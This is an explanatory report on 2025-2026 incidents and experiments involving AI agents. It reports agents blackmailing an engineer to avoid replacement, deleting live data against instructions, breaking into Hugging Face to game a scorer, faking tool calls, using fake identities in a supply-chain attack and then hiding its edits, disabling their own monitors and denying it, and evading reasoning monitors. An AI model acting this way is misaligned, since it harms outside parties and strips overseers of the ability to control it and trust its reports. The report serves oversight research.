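Many engineers would explain the Hugging Face breach more simply as poor security. The agents could not have reached another company's servers if OpenAI had isolated them properly. The UN Panel accepts this as the default interpretation and the immediate lesson, since basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked. Its more serious concern is that training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned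 models* explains that the company first saw the breach mainly as a security issue but later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

These explanations are compatible, since misalignment accounts for why the agents tried to get out and poor isolation for how they succeeded. The Indian Express's *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* connects them to an old disagreement among researchers over whether to focus on giving AI systems the right objectives or on containing them.

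Amodei has moved towards an engineering answer, arguing in a follow-up essay from November 2026 that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI and that the right choices can make it very small. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi calls this the "operational excellence" theory. Zvi agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate for superintelligence.

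Future incidents could help show whether poor engineering is the main cause of serious breaches. If it is, breaches should become rarer as companies fix known faults, even while agents improve. If agents keep finding new ways out of well-built environments, better engineering alone won't be enough. But learning from failures, as engineers normally do, works only while the failures are small enough to recover from.

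### Amodei's botnet forecast

Amodei's best-known warning came two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one at OpenAI could be capable of taking over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet". A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that an attacker controls remotely. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. By comparison, the US government estimated that NotPetya, a computer worm that spread in 2017, caused about $10 billion in damage.

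Amodei presents this forecast as a worry about what agents could do by sometime between March and September 2027. It assumes that AI progress keeps accelerating, because AI now helps build its successors, and that the future swarm is more capable than OpenAI's but about as misaligned. The swarm could do the damage only if somebody also ran it where it could escape and defenders failed to keep up.

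Security specialists disagreed about whether AI agents could take over the internet. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify, who considers a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible because its networks and technologies are so varied. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, points out that a swarm of agents needs expensive computing power, and that if it uses a commercial model, the provider can cut it off. Sabin also notes that OpenAI had switched off its agents' safety classifiers for the test.

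Lee's objection is not decisive, because not every hijacked device would have to run an AI model. Agents on a few powerful machines could break into other devices and leave ordinary malware on them, as human attackers do. Agents could also cause great harm without hijacking the whole internet. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that they could have a global impact by compromising a few widely used software providers.

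Christiano's forecast is more extreme. He sees a risk that an out-of-control swarm could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. If people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he would put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even. The UN Panel reviewed the same breach and did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It also warned against treating that uncertainty as evidence that agents will stay controllable.

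It may be hard to tell whether Amodei was right. When technical failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and US air traffic systems in November 2026, the US homeland security secretary passed on a contact's suspicion that superintelligence was responsible. The causes were a capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation, according to International Business Times UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. Dhamani asks what "take over" would mean in practice, which Amodei doesn't specify in his warning. If agents hijacked a million home routers next summer, Amodei could call it the start of what he predicted, and his critics could reply that the rest of the internet was still working.

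## Experiments on whether agents disobey, deceive or cause harm

If the argument about loss of control is right, we would expect some agents to break rules, hide what they have done or resist being replaced. Researchers test for this by putting agents under pressure and recording what they do. A result means more when it comes from many runs and the setup closely resembles ordinary work.

### What a test can establish

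A single run can prove that a behaviour is possible. If the online shop's refund agent deletes a complaint about itself in one test, the shop knows the agent can do this. The shop would need many runs to estimate how often it happens, and the estimate would apply only to the setup it tested.

To predict what will happen in real use, the shop also has to know how often the agent will face that situation. Suppose the agent deletes the complaint in 80% of test runs, but only one real case in 10,000 gives it the opportunity. The expected rate is then 0.8 × 1/10,000, or one case in 12,500. An agent that handles 1,000 cases a day would delete a complaint about once every 12 or 13 days.

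An agent that never fails in an experiment may still fail in use. If it behaves well in n independent runs, we can be 95% confident only that its true failure rate is below 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>, or roughly 3/n. After 100 runs without a failure, the rate could still be almost 3%, which would mean nearly 30 failures a day for an agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day.

### Blackmail by an email agent

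Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 leading language models, each as an email agent at a fictional company. The agent had a harmless goal, such as serving American interests, and could read sensitive messages and send emails without approval. In some versions, the agent learned that a new system would soon replace it, and in others, the company changed direction in a way that conflicted with the agent's goal.

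In the most famous version, the agent read emails implying that the engineer responsible for replacing it was having an affair. Nobody told it to use this information, but it often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer dropped the plan to replace it. In a post also called *Agentic Misalignment*, the programmer Simon Willison traces this version to the safety report for Claude Opus 4.

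All 16 models showed some harmful behaviour of this kind, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Agentic misalignment* (2025). In 100 runs each of the blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail 96% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so 80% of the time. Either the threat of replacement or the goal conflict could be enough to cause harmful behaviour. When the researchers removed both, the models almost never misbehaved. Telling the models not to do such things made blackmail rarer but did not stop it.

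The scenario is contrived. An agent would rarely learn at about the same time that it was going to be replaced and that the person responsible had a secret, and the researchers had closed off the ethical ways for it to get what it wanted. So the 96% is almost no evidence of how often office agents blackmail people. It is fair to defend the experiment as a stress test, like driving a car into a wall, as long as nobody reads the result as an accident rate. Rare situations also matter when there are enough agents. If one task in a million resembled this one, agents that did 100 million tasks a day would meet it 100 times a day.

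Another objection is that the models were playing a role. Much of the text they learn from is fiction, and in a story an affair mentioned early usually matters later. An agent playing a role can still send a real threat, but the explanation affects what we should expect elsewhere. A model that makes threats when its situation resembles a thriller might behave well in an ordinary insurance office.

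Anthropic tried to test whether Claude Opus 4 misbehaved only because it took the scenario for fiction, by asking it to consider whether its situation was real before it acted. The model resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded it was in a test. This is evidence against that explanation, but it doesn't rule out role-play, because a character in a story also believes the story is real.

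Anthropic has since reported that its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) onwards no longer resort to blackmail in this test. Better training may be the reason. But the scenario is now famous, and newer models' training data may also include descriptions of it, so a perfect score is weaker evidence than it would be on a new test.

### Agents that obeyed the wrong people

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, used a much less scripted setup. They ran six agents on the open-source OpenClaw software, four with the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two with Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, a chat channel and a command line for running almost any program. It also had an owner and written instructions that it could edit. For two weeks, 20 researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

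The researchers describe eleven cases in which they succeeded. Agents followed instructions from people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and passed unsafe habits on to each other. In a dispute about confidentiality, one agent had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its email program and never properly checked that the information was gone. Several agents reported that they had finished a task when they had not.

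These false reports may not be deception, because an agent that misreads the result of a command will also report success. Most of the failures look more like poor judgement about whom to obey than like rebellion. Such poor judgement is still a risk for the online shop, because its refund agent reads messages from strangers all day.

The main alternative explanation for the failures is bad configuration. The agents had no restrictions on their tools, some had full administrator rights, and parts of the software were faulty. A company could fix much of this without a better model. The study can't be used to estimate how often agents fail, because it gives no failure rate and the researchers were looking for failures. They also describe five unsuccessful attempts to make agents fail, including one in which an agent refused to help fake the sender of an email.

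One finding counts against the loss-of-control argument. The agents could schedule their own work and pursue a goal for days, but they rarely did. They usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act independently. Faulty scheduling may explain part of this, but after Shapira and colleagues fixed the setup, they still didn't see such independent behaviour.

### A cyber test on the live internet

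The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well agents can carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026, one of these tests ended up also testing whether agents stay within their task. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated computer network. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters against misuse.

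In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not sanctioned:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone came to harm. The unsanctioned activity began three days before AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the system on 28 July. The team stopped every run within an hour.

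Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21% of its runs, but the runs were not independent. Most of the misbehavior belonged to one long line of activity, and one agent left accounts and files online that later agents found and used. The other five models did not misbehave in their runs, but this is also weak evidence because they averaged only about nine runs each. A model that behaves well in nine runs could still misbehave more than a quarter of the time.

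AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or attacking outside targets, because with earlier models it had not been clear that such instructions were necessary. But GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its terms of service, and the lack of an explicit ban would hardly excuse an employee who used fake identities. In some runs, a mistake in the task description also led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. AISI accepts that this probably encouraged the behaviour, but some agents acted the same way when they had everything they needed.

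In *Incident Report*, Willison (2026) describes the episode as AISI accidentally attacking other organizations with the safety filters off. The open internet connection and missing filters explain why nothing stopped the agents sooner, but not why an agent looking for a piece of data decided to deceive a stranger.

### Running the same moment again

In October, AISI tried to find out why Mythos 5 had done this. It gave the model a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. The researchers repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. According to The Indian Express, the attack rate did not fall. The model often agreed that the attack would do harm and then carried it out.

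AISI calls this motivated reasoning. When Mythos 5 was wrong about the target, it always mistook a real one for a simulated one. If it had simply been confused, we would expect some errors in the other direction too. The model may have had some reason to doubt the note insisting that somebody was real, since a tester would write the same thing. But that doesn't explain why it went ahead after agreeing that the attack would be harmful.

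Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the transcript. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. Since the other models rarely or never attacked in the same situation, something about Mythos 5 made it much more likely to. But the 83% applies only to runs that have already reached a dangerous point. If only one run in 50 got that far, Mythos 5 would begin the attack in about 1.7% of all runs.

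### Attacks inside a simulation

After the July incident, AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulated environment. Other AI models generated the results of its tool calls, so no attack could reach a real network, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The agent began with a summary of earlier failed attempts at a security challenge, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*. AISI had again switched off the cyber classifiers.

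Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, although nobody had asked it to attack outside software. In such an attack, malicious code enters software that other people rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 in none. The percentages for Astra and Sol would fit 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs each. With that many runs, the 95% ranges would be about 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol, so the gap would be unlikely to be due to chance.

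AISI then changed the instructions to restrict the agent to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet. This is closer to disobedience than anything in the July test, because the instructions now set a limit.

Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply saying to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An employee who asked whether to break into a supplier's office would not normally take an out-of-office message as a yes. But the reply Astra received was ambiguous, and a firm "no" might have stopped some of the attacks.

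The 29.2% also reflects both willingness and skill, because it counts only completed attacks. A less capable model may try just as often and fail. Results from three OpenAI models don't establish that agents generally behave worse as they become more capable. AISI had reported in July that every model in an analysis of its cyber tests tried to cheat some of the time, with no clear trend as capability rose.

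According to Socket, OpenAI said that Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time in one of OpenAI's own tests and Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a LessWrong post, argues that the improvement is much smaller in realistic settings. In a simulation of coding work with OpenAI's Codex, monitors flagged seriously misaligned behaviour about half as often in Astra as in Sol, but flagged milder misbehaviour almost equally often in both. The post concludes that OpenAI's training fixed particular failures without fixing their cause.

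That pattern would also fit a real but partial improvement, and halving the serious cases has some value. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now acknowledges that observing no failures does not prove a model is reliable in other settings.

### Models that recognize the test

AISI considers awareness of the simulation the main limitation of its Astra results. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual because it expects somebody to grade it, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Test awareness can therefore make an agent look safer or more dangerous than it is, and it is hard to know by how much.

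Hiding a test from an agent is difficult. AISI (2026) reported in April that an OpenClaw agent inside one of its sandboxes had worked out the organization's name and the identity of one of its human operators, despite measures to prevent this. Agents may find a test harder to recognize when the tasks are more ordinary. When researchers built simulated coding sessions to resemble real use of Claude Code, the models they tested did little better than chance at telling the simulated sessions from real ones.

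Researchers can also read a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects it is being tested. OpenAI looks for "verbalized metagaming", its term for a model reasoning about how it will be graded or rewarded. But a model may recognize a test without writing this down. OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade the monitors that read their reasoning, mostly when researchers had instructed them to. It saw no sign that the models hid reasoning inside unrelated text.

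An agent that behaves well only when it believes its actions are real can still do damage if it wrongly believes they are simulated. If Mythos 5 really did believe that the maintainer was part of a simulation, its behaviour would be easier to excuse, but the maintainer would have been no safer. Anthropic also found that some of its models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access when a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

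Published safety scores give a company little help in choosing the safest agent. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran 12 models through four safety tests and compared the rankings. Agreement was 0.10 on a measure that equals 1 if all four rankings are identical and would average 0.25 if they were unrelated. The tests covered different dangers, such as harmful requests and planted instructions, so a model could do well on one and badly on another without either test being wrong. An online shop would learn more from running its own refund agent on a copy of its systems, with some dishonest customers and an approval request that nobody answers.

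## Agents that acted without authorization in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an app with an agent from the coding company Replit. He had told it to make no more changes without his permission. The agent deleted the app's live database anyway, including records of more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data.

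An unauthorized action like this can happen because the instruction is unclear, the permissions are too wide, the barriers around the agent are too weak (a failure of containment), the monitoring is too slow, or the model does what it was told not to do. Lemkin's instruction was clear, so the model's behaviour was partly at fault. But the permissions were the bigger failure, because the agent was able to delete live data and only an instruction in a conversation prohibited it. Replit's chief executive apologized, and the company began to separate test databases from live ones. Lemkin could have stopped the agent at any time, but he learned of the deletion only afterwards.

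### The Hugging Face breach

A year later, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. Each agent received a program with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off its usual cyber safeguards to see the models' full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes, which were supposed to keep them off the internet and away from each other.

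Some of the tasks were probably impossible, since OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the instructions told agents to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other method would fail. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

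They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents starting on 8 July. About 1,200 of them discovered one another through an internal software service, which they turned into a message board. In less than a week they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

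Tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that could do their task had little reason to look for another way to pass.

Most of the agents never found the board, but of the 533 that had been on it for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. Their written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected the results to be useful to all of them, and because they tended to help their "peers". OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, which may partly explain this. Some agents also recruited others, persuading those with little budget left to try experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks.

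### Why they attacked

Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. In its technical timeline, it described the whole intrusion as "an attempt to cheat the evaluation" (quoted in Bruce Schneier, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI also says that the agents were looking for solutions.

METR, however, thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, so they no longer needed a stolen answer. But they believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for getting the flag in the wrong way.

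METR had better evidence about motive than Hugging Face, which could see only what the agents did, because METR had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Its investigation still had serious limits. The three investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the attack, to analyse most of it. They noticed that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. OpenAI also chose which dates the investigation could cover and had the right to redact the report. However, OpenAI and METR agreed on the questions together, and METR says it noted any redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

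Under either account, this was reward hacking, since the agents were trying to get a passing score on tasks they couldn't do. In METR's account, they broke into another company to get around a check on how they had obtained their flags. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

The accounts also differ on whether agents managed to falsify their records. METR found faked tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined. All the faked calls were small experiments, and the agents reasoned about fooling the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. The two statements may refer to different logs. If they refer to the same ones, METR's finding is more worrying, because investigators depend on those logs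 to find out what an agent did.

### What the agents reached

According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines. They also collected credentials for the company's private network and messaging platform. They went from running code on one server to having high-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

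Hugging Face's timeline sounds milder. It lists five datasets as the only customer content the agents accessed, and their names suggest a connection with the test. Both accounts can be true, because the agents may have gained access to most of the systems while reading only those five datasets.

The two companies also give different dates for the incident. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions over roughly four and a half days, starting on 9 July, while OpenAI dates the compromise itself to 11–13 July. The longer period includes preparations on other companies' systems. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI later updated its account to report limited use of four accounts on outside services.

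The known damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or apps. Agents altered one private code repository and proposed a change to it, but the change never became part of the company's software. Hugging Face had to replace credentials, rebuild machines and keep staff working around the clock. Agents trying to cause harm could have done much more with the same access.

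### When people noticed

OpenAI had several chances to discover the problem before Hugging Face did:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8–13 May | During training, agents try to get around a blocked internet connection and begin leaving notes for one another |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet; around this time, an OpenAI team sees some of this activity |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the ExploitGym agents, but they decide the test can continue |
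| 5 July | After the shared service crashes, staff find that somebody has taken administrator control of it, and they shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which then cuts them off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach without knowing who was behind it |
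| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads the company to its agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response. It says that in early July the managers in charge of incident response did not understand how important the message board was.

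On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, it contacted Hugging Face again about stolen credentials it had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled some of them. That was how OpenAI found out it was responsible for the attack, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

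Hugging Face noticed sooner, partly because it used AI to sort its security alerts. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked them because the evidence looked like an attack. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run themselves.

The breach involved nearly every kind of failure. Containment failed because the sandboxes shared a service that agents could exploit, and monitoring failed because the right people did not understand the alerts. Permissions were too broad because many agents used the same login to that service. The models also broke a rule they had been given. The instructions seem to have contributed least, although Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt.

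OpenAI argues that its customers are much better protected. In its preliminary experiments, the instructions and harness from its commercial products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. That may not be enough when thousands of agents can communicate. A hundredfold reduction would turn 700 attackers into seven, but at Hugging Face a single agent found a way in and hundreds of others copied it.

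### Whether anyone could stop it

From 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face could lock the agents out but couldn't switch them off, and OpenAI, which could have switched them off, didn't know it needed to. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment around the start of 12 July. METR doesn't know why, so part of the attack may have ended without anyone deciding to end it.

Material that an agent left behind also remained after its run ended. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found what the earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator access to OpenAI's research systems. This set off the alert that led OpenAI to discover the breach.

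OpenAI regained control once it understood what was happening. It blocked the test, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and, on 25 July, stopped all training of the research model. By 23 July, staff had reported that everything running on that family of models was off, but six days later they found another version still in use. OpenAI was able to shut down agents, but only those it knew about. For about nine days after the break-in began, it could not direct or constrain its agents, even though it could have stopped them within hours of finding out.

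### Anthropic's three break-ins

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports three cases in which a Claude model gained access to a real organization's systems. Anthropic found them by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, according to *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026).

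The main cause was a failure of containment. *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* (Valverde, 2026) explains that an error left the internet connection open after a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner. Anthropic says that the models were not trying to escape. Its instructions were also at fault, because it had told some models that they were in a simulation. A model that attacks a real company because its developer said the company was fictional is less to blame than the agents at OpenAI, which recognized that they had left their task.

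Anthropic's monitoring was arguably worse than OpenAI's. The break-ins took place between April and July, and nobody at the company noticed them until it reviewed the records. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three victims hadn't noticed either. Anthropic could have ended any of these runs, but for weeks or months it didn't know it had a reason to.

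Anthropic disclosed another incident in September. Containment also failed in a test of Google's Gemini, and the model got into three companies' systems. These cases and the AISI test that reached a real open-source project suggest that leading AI developers and testers had trusted their sandboxes too much.

### Incidents during ordinary work

The cases OpenAI disclosed on 25 September involved US government websites, and most of the activity OpenAI had reviewed came from routine research tasks, according to WVIA's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026). That makes them harder to dismiss than break-ins during hacking tests, where people had asked the agents to hack something.

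Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* describes three main cases that differ in seriousness. Agents read public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission sites, and OpenAI found no sign of a compromise. At the Census Bureau, agents accessed public data with developers' credentials they had found online. At the Department of Education, an agent apparently from OpenAI tried a crude hack and failed. The research lab Transluce discovered that attempt and also found activity aimed at other agencies, though it could not clearly trace some of that activity to OpenAI.

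Reading a public page hardly counts as misconduct, but using somebody else's credentials does, even if the data is public, and an attempted hack is serious even if it fails. The credential use and attempted hacking are mainly failures of model behaviour, since some agents looked for weaknesses when ordinary methods did not work. Monitoring failed too, because OpenAI learned of some of these tasks from outsiders. Transluce found some of the evidence on the open web and had to report it to OpenAI, which could presumably have ended the tasks at any time.

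In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents doing its programming work had interfered with their own supervision. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two cases. In the first, someone had told an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol not to send messages on the workplace chat app. The agent took this as permission to switch off alerts to the security team on 3 October. The instruction was partly to blame, because an alert is a kind of message, but few employees would have read it that way.

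Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer it hadn't. It may have lied or lost track of what it had removed. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether its models follow instructions too zealously or specifically tend to avoid monitoring.

Either way, the agents' permissions were a problem because they let the agents change the systems that monitored them. OpenAI's staff could still stop both agents, but staff are less likely to notice what an unmonitored agent does.

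### How many incidents there are

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted about 340 reported incidents in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, or 11.3 a day. The Centre has drawn such cases largely from people's online posts about their AI systems. It has counted behaviour such as ignoring instructions or deceiving a user, so most of the incidents are probably far less serious than a break-in.

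News coverage may also have raised the count, because those 30 days included Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI's admission and Anthropic's three cases. Suppose 1,000 agents a day do something that would qualify, and people normally report one case in 200, or five a day. If the news made users twice as likely to look for such behaviour and post about it, the count would rise to ten with no change in what the agents did. Growth in the number of people using agents could also raise the count, even if each agent became safer.

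However, reports miss many incidents. Two of Anthropic's victims had noticed nothing, and OpenAI didn't notice its own agents' attack for more than a week. The Centre's figure is therefore good evidence that people often report such behaviour, but it can't show how common the behaviour is or whether agents are getting worse.

Stricter definitions give much smaller totals. METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Even a careful total depends on what counts as one incident. The Hugging Face breach could be counted as one incident, 700 (one for each agent) or 17,600 (one for each action).

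Entry dates can also distort incident counts. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor, combines Anthropic's three break-ins into one event dated 1 September. Counting by entry date would give one new incident in September instead of three from the spring and summer. Near misses are also hard to classify. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed a case involving scripts for copying emails, which were never sent. A count of unauthorized behaviour might include this case, but a count of harm would not.

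A rate would be more useful than a total, but it depends heavily on what the agents had the opportunity to do. Anthropic's three break-ins in 141,000 runs is a rate of about one in 47,000. In AISI's July test, where the agents had an open internet connection, about one run in 12 included unsanctioned actions. These rates can't be compared directly, because the two organizations counted different things and many of Anthropic's runs may have had no way to reach a real company.

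Surveys by companies that sell security software deserve even more caution. In a 2025 survey by SailPoint, which sells tools for controlling access to computer systems, 80% of companies said their agents had taken unintended actions. SailPoint benefits if its customers are worried, though its figure may still be accurate. The figure is weak evidence of how many companies suffered damage, because an unintended action can be as harmless as opening the wrong file.

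### The dispute over "rogue"

Newspapers often call these agents "rogue". A critic writing for the technology blog Techdirt argues that the word hides failures by people and companies. OpenAI's conduct strongly supports this argument. Its staff saw the agents' activity in June, let the test continue, and restarted it two days after finding that an intruder had taken control of a shared service. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also emphasizes gaps in monitoring and governance. Readers who imagine a machine that turned against its makers may not ask who decided to restart the test.

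Stuart Russell, however, counts recent breaches as significant loss-of-control events. The Hugging Face breach also supports his view, since the agents broke an explicit rule, recognized that they were doing so and tried to hide it from the scorer. Fortune (2026) suggested in July that the AI did not know it was hacking and was just completing a task, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The employee may be right that the agent meant no damage, but METR's later review of the agents' reasoning makes it hard to believe that they saw nothing wrong.

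These views can be combined, since an agent can take a harmful action that the people responsible for it failed to prevent. "Rogue" is a fair description of the agents at OpenAI, as long as it only means that they knowingly went beyond their instructions. It fits Anthropic's cases badly, because the developer had misinformed some of the models about where they were. "Careless" describes the Replit agent better than "rogue" does. "Unauthorized" covers all of these cases without implying a motive.

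The choice of word may affect who is held responsible for the damage. Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compares the breach to the Morris worm, a program that spread out of control after graduate student Robert Tappan Morris released it in 1988. A court convicted Morris, and an appeals court held that prosecutors had to show only that he meant to access other people's computers, not that he meant to damage them. OpenAI's staff do not seem to have intended their agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, so a criminal case against the staff would be much harder. A civil negligence claim would not require proof of that intent, and the June and July alerts would probably be important evidence.

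## What an agent adds to deliberate misuse

In misuse, an agent does what its user wants, and the user wants to cause harm. How much the agent adds to the harm depends on what the user could have done without it. If a thief could find some information with a search engine in ten minutes, an agent that finds it in one minute hardly helps him.

Uplift is how much AI raises a person's chance of achieving something, compared with the other means available. Marginal risk is the extra harm we should expect as a result. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that researchers can measure uplift with a controlled trial, in which one group attempts a task with the model and a similar group attempts it without. The review criticizes one company's safety framework for setting its danger threshold at "material uplift" beyond other public research or tools without saying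 how much uplift is material.

The result also depends on which tools the second group may use. A new model looks less dangerous when that group has last year's models than when it has only a search engine. If each new model multiplied a person's chance of success by 1.1, no single release would look alarming, but ten releases would multiply the chance by about 2.6 (1.1<sup>10</sup>).

### Knowledge, skill and labour

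A thief who claims refunds from the online shop for kettles that arrived intact needs knowledge, skill and labour. He has to know what the returns policy covers, make false complaints believable, and file and follow up enough claims to make the fraud worth his time.

The policy is on the shop's website, so an agent adds almost no knowledge. A chatbot can already help him write the complaints. An agent mainly adds labour and the practical skill of carrying out many steps and recovering when one fails. If he can manage 10 claims a day by hand and his agent manages 500, he can steal 50 times as much, even if each claim is no more convincing.

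In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) classify uplift by its effect on attacks. Efficacy uplift is a higher chance that an attack succeeds, volume uplift is a larger number of attacks, and target uplift is the ability to attack bigger or better-defended victims. The thief's agent gives him a great deal of volume uplift but little efficacy or target uplift.

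### A thousand beginners and ten experts

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates risk by multiplying how often people attempt something harmful, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm each success does. It first estimates the risk without AI, to show what AI adds.

Here is an invented example in which everyone makes one attempt:

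| Group | People | Chance of success without an agent | Chance with an agent | Extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 1,000 | 1% | 3% | 20 |
| Experts | 10 | 50% | 60% | 1 |

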